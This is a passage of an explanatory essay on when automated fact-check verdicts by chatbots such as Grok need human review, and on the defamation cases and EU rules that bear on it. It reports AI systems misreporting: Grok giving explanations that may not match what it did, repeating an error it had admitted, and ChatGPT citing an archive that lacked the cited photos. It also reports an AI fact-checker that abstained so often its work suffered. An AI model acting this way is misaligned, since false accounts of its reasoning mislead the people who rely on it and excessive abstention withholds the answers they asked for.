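High stakes alone don't justify delaying a verdict, because they often make delay more harmful too. When users asked Grok whether Mallinson was the killer, a wrong answer could put him in danger, but so could an hour of silence while the rumour spread. Grok could safely have replied at once that it had found no police statement or news report naming him, but an answer confirming the rumour should have waited for a human reviewer.

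### Predicting the harm

A platform can't measure the harm of a verdict before publishing it, so it has to make a prediction. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, describes a method that fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have been trying since 2024. It draws on a comparison of 250 inaccurate or misleading claims, some of which had caused harm while others much like them had not. The user asks three questions in order:

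1. Would the claim, if believed, give people a substantially false understanding of the facts?
2. Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm if they act on it?
3. Do those people have the capacity and the motivation to act?

How many people must believe a claim before it does harm depends on the kind of harm. A boycott seriously hurts a large company only if thousands of people act. But in 2016 one man, acting alone, attacked a Washington pizza restaurant over a false story that powerful people were abusing children there. A few claims can do damage even if nobody believes them, for example by distressing someone with a history of trauma.

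Cunliffe-Jones designed the method for choosing which false claims to check. A platform could apply it to an automated verdict by assuming the verdict is wrong and asking the same questions. If Grok wrongly rejected Berg's figure for electricity demand, many voters would probably have to believe the verdict before it affected her career. If Grok wrongly confirmed that Mallinson was a murderer, one violent person who believed it would be enough to put Mallinson in danger. A small audience is therefore a good reason to skip review of the verdict on Berg, but not of the verdict on Mallinson.

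The method may underrate damage to a reputation. It counts only objectively verifiable harm, such as violence, illness or lost business, so it might not count public humiliation that has no further consequences. When a true claim is misjudged as false, the method treats the error as adding slightly to people's undue distrust of information. Cunliffe-Jones also acknowledges that different users may apply the questions inconsistently, and wants independent researchers to compare the predictions with what happens.

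### Alternatives to reviewing everything

A platform could review only the verdicts that name a person or allege wrongdoing. It could also withhold verdicts during breaking news, show evidence without a verdict, or publish immediately and offer a fast appeal. The table applies each policy to three cases: Berg's statistic, Caron's photograph, and an invented post in which a tenant, Lena Holt, names her former landlord and accuses them of illegally keeping her deposit.

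| Policy | Berg's statistic | Holt's accusation | Caron's photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review verdicts that name a person or allege wrongdoing | Usually no review, because the verdict concerns a number | Review | No review if the wording alone decides, because giving a wrong place and date accuses nobody |
| Withhold verdicts during breaking news | No effect on a figure from 2017 | No effect on a private dispute | Delays the mistake but may not prevent it |
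| Show evidence without a verdict | Works if the software finds the right table | Little to show, and a risk of exposing private details | Would probably reveal that the pictures don't match |
| Publish at once, with a fast appeal | Works well, since Berg's staff have the source | Holt may not see the verdict in time | Helps if the decision comes before screenshots spread |

A filter based on names and allegations would have missed Caron, because the accusation came from other users and not from Grok.

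Bozkurt and colleagues' proposal, which draws on interviews with fact-checkers, has a similar weakness. They suggest that AI sort posts by their stakes. Volunteers with AI help would handle simple claims, and professionals would investigate those that are highly contested, need expertise or could cause harm. Their examples of simple, low-stakes claims include old images presented as current. Grok wrongly said Caron's photograph was one of these, so an AI sorter could easily have sent the photograph to volunteers.

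A platform could close this gap by also having people review any verdict that calls a news picture old, staged or fake. In Wack and Warren's data, 5% of the answered requests concerned the authenticity of an image or video. If the same share applies to "false" verdicts, the extra rule would cover about 100 verdicts a day. The number may be higher, because some disputes about pictures were probably among the 89.8% classed as disputes about facts.

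Holt's case is hard because a verdict of "false" makes her look like a liar and "true" makes the landlord look like a cheat. The evidence is in a tenancy agreement and bank records that a search engine can't read. A reviewer could ask both of them for documents, but most platforms would do better to publish no verdict on a dispute like this.

Withholding verdicts during breaking news helps only if better evidence arrives in the meantime. Grok admitted its mistake about Caron's photograph and then repeated it the next day, so a pause of a few hours might have changed nothing. Full Fact's repeat questions suggest it would be better to wait until a reliable organisation has published something about the picture.

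An automated fact-checker can also withhold verdicts too often. In *TRUST Agents*, Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata and colleagues (2026) built one that can answer "uncertain" when its evidence is mixed, sparse or weak. A more elaborate version, which splits a claim into parts and has several simulated judges assess each one, abstained so often that its performance suffered.

Showing the evidence without a verdict avoids most of the delay, and it suits statistics well. In the study behind *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, people audited the AI's conclusions mainly by using charts of the underlying data. Some looked at the AI's answer first and then confirmed it by hand, while others began with the data. A reader of Berg's post could compare her 3% with a chart of electricity demand. A chart of all energy demand would still mislead, but an attentive reader might notice the mismatch from its title.

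For photographs, the software would have to show the older picture it reports as a match. If Grok had shown its supposed match beside the photograph of Mariam Dawwas, many readers could have seen the mistake, though hostile readers might still have ignored it.

A fast appeal takes little of reviewers' time, because they see only disputed verdicts. It works best for people like Berg, who have staff to watch for verdicts and send in documents. Holt might hear about hers from a neighbour a week later. Appeals also need someone independent to decide them, and even professional fact-checking offers little independent review. The International Fact-Checking Network's *Our Complaints Policy* directs a complaint about a fact-check to the organisation that wrote it, or to a press regulator if the organisation belongs to one. The network does not hear appeals, though it can suspend organisations that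 break its code. Full Fact notes that no independent public-interest body systematically evaluates chatbots' accuracy.

### Which verdicts should wait

Human approval before publication is most clearly worth the delay when a verdict would confirm an accusation against an identifiable person, or publicly label a private individual's account of their own experience as false. Verdicts that a widely shared news picture is old, staged or fake should also wait for approval. A mistake in any of these cases can do serious harm that the person affected may be unable to undo. Platforms can reasonably publish most other verdicts at once, including one on Berg's statistic, as long as they show the evidence and offer an appeal.

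Some verdicts published immediately will spread further than expected. The platform could send any verdict to a reviewer once it passes, say, 1,000 views. This should add little work, since the typical Grok reply gets a few dozen. The count would not include views of screenshots that people post elsewhere.

Verdicts held for human review need a deadline, or a long queue would leave false statements unchallenged as well as protecting true ones. For example, if no reviewer has decided within half an hour, the platform could show what official sources have and have not confirmed, without a verdict. In a case like Holt's, where even the search results might expose private details, the platform should show nothing until a reviewer has reviewed the case.

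## Who is legally responsible, and when the law requires a human

A company may have people review its verdicts because it fears losing a lawsuit or because a law requires it. Defamation law determines whether someone like Aymeric Caron could win a case against the company behind a wrong verdict, but it doesn't mention human review. Three provisions of European Union law do refer to human involvement, but none requires a person to check a verdict before publication.

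### What a claimant has to prove

Defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to others, that damages the reputation of the person it is about. Lawyers call the communication "publication", even if only one other person reads it. In most places the claimant must also prove fault and some kind of harm.

In the United States, the degree of fault that must be proved depends on who is suing. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, or carelessness. In England, where Christi Hill could sue, claimants generally don't have to prove fault, but they must show that the statement has caused serious harm to their reputation or is likely to.

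Suppose Anna Berg correctly posts that electricity demand grew by 3%, a chatbot publicly replies that it grew by 2%, and she sues in the United States. Being told she got a figure wrong is unlikely to disgrace her. She would have a much stronger case if the chatbot had said, "Berg invented this figure." But she would still have to show that somebody at the company knew the reply was false or had serious doubts about it. If the software replies by itself, there may be no such person.

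### Why fact-check ratings can count as opinion

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects opinions but not false statements of fact. An opinion can imply a fact, so a publisher can't escape liability just by adding "I think".

John Stossel, a journalist with more than a million followers on Facebook, posted a video in September 2020 arguing that bad policies were the main cause of that year's forest fires in California. Facebook put a "Missing Context" label on it. The label linked to an article on the fact-checking site Climate Feedback about the claim that poor management, not climate change, causes forest fires. The article rated that claim misleading. Stossel sued, saying he had never made the claim, because his video acknowledged that climate change plays a part. He also sued over a "Partly False" label on a second video. He said his advertising income, which had been about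 $10,000 a month, fell by nearly half after that label appeared.

Virginia DeMarchi, a federal magistrate judge in California, dismissed *Stossel v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* (2022) on 11 October 2022. She held that the ratings expressed a reviewer's subjective judgement of the videos, and that calling the process a "fact-check" didn't make that judgement a statement of objective fact. The linked articles also set out the facts behind the ratings, and Stossel hadn't identified any of them as false. Goldman (2022), in *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Its Fact-Checking Explanations*, called this another example of how linking to sources can turn a statement into protected opinion.

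The decision on "Partly False" is more surprising, because anyone can check whether a video contains factual errors. It is easier to defend if it applies to the rating together with its explanation, rather than to the two words alone.

The political commentator Candace Owens lost a similar case for a different reason. In March 2020 she wrote on Facebook that US officials were overstating deaths from COVID-19, and Lead Stories marked the post "False" and "Hoax Alert". In *Owens v. Lead Stories, LLC*, Judge Karsnitz (2021) ruled that Owens had not alleged facts that would make the "False" rating untrue. Her main source was an article in which a British pathologist discussed deaths in the United Kingdom and said that countries count them differently. The judge also noted that opinions can contain assertions of fact, so the ruling doesn't establish that "False" is an opinion.

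Owens argued that "Hoax Alert" accused her of lying. The judge held that readers would instead take the phrase as an exaggerated way of saying the post was inaccurate. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in a two-paragraph order, according to FOX 29's *Delaware court upholds dismissal of Candace Owens lawsuit*.

An explicit accusation of lying may get less protection. In June 2025, Fox News displayed the caption "Gavin Lied About Trump's Call" after Gavin Newsom denied that a phone call had taken place. Trump had said they spoke "a day ago", but the call was several days old, and the programme cut those words from its clip. Newsom sued, and on 30 April 2026 a Delaware judge let the case proceed, finding it conceivable that the accusation was not protected opinion and that Fox knew it was false. The Delaware Supreme Court refused an early appeal on 6 August (*Fox News Network, LLC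 v. Newsom*, 2026). Newsom still has to prove his case, which concerns a verdict by people, not software.

As in Caron's case, it is usually other users, not the software, who call the speaker a liar. The speaker may therefore have a stronger claim against those users than against the company whose software misled them.

### Whether this reasoning suits a machine

DeMarchi's reasoning depends on a reviewer having formed a judgement and shown readers the basis for it. Grok's answer about Caron's photograph, by contrast, named a girl, a country and a month. Anyone could check these details, and all of them were wrong, so a court would have difficulty treating them as a matter of interpretation.

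Links would not necessarily protect the company either. An opinion based on disclosed facts loses its protection if those facts are false and damaging. ChatGPT supported its verdict on Newsom's photographs of sleeping troops by citing an archive that did not contain them. Most of Grok's answers in early 2026 named no source, so readers could not see what the verdicts were based on. A report like DEFAME's, which includes its evidence and reasoning, is closer to the articles in Stossel's case. The opinion defence therefore gives companies a reason to show their evidence, but not to have a person check it.

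A company could say that its software's verdict is the company's own opinion. But it would then be harder for the company to argue that the verdict was machine output for which nobody was responsible.

Another part of the Stossel ruling could help companies more. DeMarchi found that the disputed text described a claim in the video and did not say that Stossel had made it. She cited an earlier case in which a Facebook notice calling a link malicious was not a statement about the user who posted it. By the same reasoning, Grok's answer was about a photograph, not Caron, even though people used it to call him dishonest.

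Grok wrongly named Michael Mallinson as a murder suspect. US defamation law may offer more to victims of misidentification like him than to people whose true statements a machine has rejected.

### What courts have decided about AI answers

Section 230, a US law, generally prevents people from suing a platform over what its users post, so X is unlikely to be liable for users' accusations against Mallinson. DeMarchi did not need to decide whether the law also covered Facebook's fact-check labels. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, argues that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content. If so, X may have less protection for notes written by its own AI than for notes written by volunteers.

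The table lists five US disputes over AI answers. The law firm Quinn Emanuel is the source for Battle. *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese article from 報新聞, is the source for Wolf River and for Starbuck's dispute with Meta.

| Dispute | What the AI allegedly said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Battle v. Microsoft | An aerospace educator was a convicted terrorist with nearly the same name | The court sent the case to arbitration on 23 October 2024 |
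| Walters v. OpenAI | A radio host faced an accusation of embezzlement | The court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | An activist took part in the 2021 Capitol riot | The parties settled in August 2025 for an undisclosed sum |
| Wolf River v. Google | A state attorney general was suing a solar company | On 9 January 2026 a federal court returned the case to a state court, because Google had moved it too late |
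| Starbuck v. Google | The same activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | The court refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026 |

None of these answers was a verdict on something the claimant had said, so the cases resemble Mallinson's more than Caron's. Only the Walters ruling decided whether the company was liable.

### Walters: a reader who didn't believe it

Mark Walters hosts a radio programme about gun rights. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and ChatGPT produced a false summary in which the suit accused Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights organisation. Walters sued OpenAI. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) reports that the Georgia court dismissed his claim partly because ChatGPT showed users warnings about mistakes and Riehl admitted he had not believed the answer.

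The court had other grounds. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes its finding that Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would invent things, but the court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. The court also found no actual malice, since Walters had not challenged expert evidence of OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

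A person discredited by a wrong verdict on X could have a much stronger case. Riehl was a single sceptical reader who had seen the warnings and discovered the error within 90 minutes. People who see Grok's reply in a thread or a screenshot may never have seen a warning. Arsen Ostrovsky could also point to strangers who repeated Grok's answer while calling him a crisis actor. Goldman observes that lawsuits of this kind would be pointless if warnings were always enough to defeat them.

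The finding on negligence still lets a claimant argue for human review. Courts judge carefulness partly by what others in the same business do, so a claimant could point to the reviews that Full Fact requires. A chatbot company would reply that it is in a different business, where nobody reviews answers before publication. Goldman notes that a company as large as OpenAI in effect sets its own industry's standard. A claimant would have a stronger case if the court compared Grok with fact-checkers, since X's users ask it to check facts.

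### Starbuck: a company that had received warnings

Robby Starbuck's case against Google concerns 22 answers from August to October 2025. They falsely accused him of rape, stalking and shooting a man, among other things, and some attributed the accusations to a nonexistent ex-wife. Google argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged that other people had received the answers, that Google had acted with actual malice, or that he had suffered damage. It did not argue that the answers were true.

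Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, rejected all three arguments, but only as reasons for dismissing the case at the outset. At that stage, Delaware judges assume the factual allegations are true and ask whether the claimant could possibly succeed. This standard helped Starbuck with some of his weaker evidence. He alleged that Google's AI had generated a response stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that he was relying on a program he accused of constant falsehoods. The judge replied that the figure might still be correct and that both sides could investigate it later.

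Two parts of the decision are relevant to public verdicts. In Delaware, unlike in the Georgia case, a claimant doesn't have to prove that a reader believed the statement. The judge also declined to dismiss the case on the basis of Google's warnings to users, because she had no evidence of their wording or of who had seen them. Google may still win on that point.

To prove actual malice, a claimant has to show what the people responsible for a publication knew, since a company as such has no state of mind. Starbuck says Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 answers. The judge had not seen the letters, but she found it possible that they identified the false claims, reached the right people and led to no correction. If Starbuck can prove this, it would be evidence of malice even though no employee wrote or approved the answers.

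A person harmed by one wrong verdict should therefore tell the company, preferably in writing. Correcting the chatbot in a public thread may not be enough, because its reply isn't evidence that any employee read the complaint. The evidence would be stronger if an employee clearly knew about the error, as X's head of product knew about Grok's mistake over the fires in Tehran.

Lawsuits are a slow and expensive way to correct a verdict. The Australian mayor Brian Hood helped expose a bribery scandal, but ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for it. According to 報新聞, he threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 and gave up in 2024, mainly because of the cost. The article covers his dispute and four of the five in the table up to 15 November 2026, and finds no award of damages in any of them.

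### German courts and the company's own speech

A German court can order someone to stop spreading a false statement of fact that harms a person or organisation, without first finding fault. This makes such an order easier to get than damages, which require fault.

In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued such an order against xAI, the developer of Grok. Grok's account on X had said that taxpayers funded the campaign organisation Campact, which Campact denied. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement. The order was interim, and the post made a claim about Campact's finances rather than rating something Campact had said. Still, the case is closer to the public verdicts on X than any of the US cases, because it concerned a public post by Grok.

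Forrester reported in October 2026 that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. If other courts agree, companies will struggle to argue that they only supplied a tool. Caron could then ask a court to stop Grok from repeating the claim that his photograph came from Yemen. He would still have to show that the statement harmed him and not just the photograph's credibility.

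### Three European rules that mention people

Suppose Berg lives in the EU and a platform's software wrongly rates her post false. The platform's chatbot announces the rating in a public reply, and the platform shows the post to fewer people.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article, partly to clarify the exception for contracts.

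The public reply to Berg probably isn't a decision of this kind. It may change what readers think of her, but it doesn't determine her rights or her access to a service. Reducing the reach of her post might qualify if the effect were serious enough, for instance if she earned her living from her posts, as Stossel partly did.

A judgement of the EU's Court of Justice on 7 December 2023 could extend the rule to some verdicts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could avoid the rule by leaving the last step to the bank, which would often be unable to explain the score.

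The same argument could apply if an employer dismissed someone largely because an automated fact-checker had called their statement false. The company behind the verdict might then have to provide human intervention, even though the employer made the decision to dismiss. This would stretch a judgement about credit scores and contracts, and EU countries can exempt journalism from these rules. The argument would not help Berg if only strangers on the internet relied on the verdict.

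Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely approve whatever the software decides. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The clearest requirement for a human is in the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. Under Article 20, all but the smallest online platforms must give users at least six months to complain, free of charge, about certain decisions, such as removing a post or restricting its visibility because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise how these complaints are decided, and platforms may not decide them "solely on the basis of automated means".

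Berg could use this procedure if the platform had shown her post to fewer people for breaking a rule against misinformation. The platform could make that decision without a human. A person would have to be involved only if she complained, and by then the verdict would already have taken effect.

The chatbot's reply is harder for Berg to challenge because it doesn't restrict her post. She could report the reply as illegal, for example as defamation. If the platform refused to remove it, she could complain, and the rule on qualified staff would apply to her complaint. The platform might object that the procedure covers information from its users, not answers from its own chatbot. If that objection succeeded, the platform would find it harder to claim in a defamation case that the answer wasn't its own.

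The third provision, Article 50(4) of the AI Act, covers disclosure. Anyone who uses AI professionally to generate text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the provision applies from 2 August 2026.

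This gives publishers only a weak incentive to review. A platform can comply without any review by labelling the verdict as AI-generated, and a reply under Grok's name may already make that clear. The label would not correct an error about Berg. For AI-written Community Notes, X could argue that volunteer raters carry out human review, but it could use the exemption only if somebody also accepted editorial responsibility for the note. The raters surely haven't, and X might rather label the note than accept that responsibility itself.

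Together, the three rules would give Berg a human decision on some complaints and, in unusual cases, on how others use a verdict. Requiring a person to approve verdicts before publication, even only the most dangerous ones, would go well beyond any of these rules.

### Someone to answer for the verdict

Besides catching errors, human review might give the injured person someone who can answer for the verdict. A reviewer who approved the verdict on Berg can explain what evidence there was and why it seemed good enough. Grok can't be relied on for this, because it may generate a plausible explanation that doesn't match what actually happened.

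A record of the review could also help her in court. It would show whether the reviewer opened the report on electricity demand, noticed that the 2% referred to all energy, or had doubts and approved the verdict anyway. In a US case about a public figure, such doubts could be evidence of actual malice, which is hard to find when software publishes by itself.

For the same reason, a company may prefer not to have reviewers. If nobody examines a verdict, nobody at the company can know it is false, at least until the victim complains. A company that does use reviewers may be tempted to have them approve verdicts too quickly to learn anything about them. It could then tell a court it had taken care, and the reviewer could truthfully deny having had any doubts.

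A person who reviews automated verdicts might be blamed for the system's mistakes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in a 2019 paper on "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of the paper's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control of the aircraft. Public discussion focused on the pilots' errors, although years of flying with automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

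The objection is weaker as a point about legal liability. Employers are generally liable for what their employees do at work, so Berg could sue the company and would have little reason to sue a reviewer with much less money. Elish's argument is about blame more broadly, including who loses a job and which faults investigators look for. Even if a court ordered the company to pay, the company could still dismiss the reviewer.

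Accountability alone is therefore a poor reason to require prior approval. The Hamburg court held xAI responsible for a post without needing a reviewer who had approved it, and a legislature could make companies responsible for all public verdicts in the same way. Such a rule would give Berg a company to sue and let the company decide how to prevent errors. The company might choose reviewers, better software or fewer verdicts, and would bear the cost if it chose badly.

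A company that uses reviewers can avoid the worst of Elish's problem by accepting responsibility for every verdict in its own name. It should record which reviewer made the decision, how long they had, and what evidence the software supplied. If the record shows that the reviewer had 12 seconds and no sources, an investigator can see that the fault lies with the people who designed the job.
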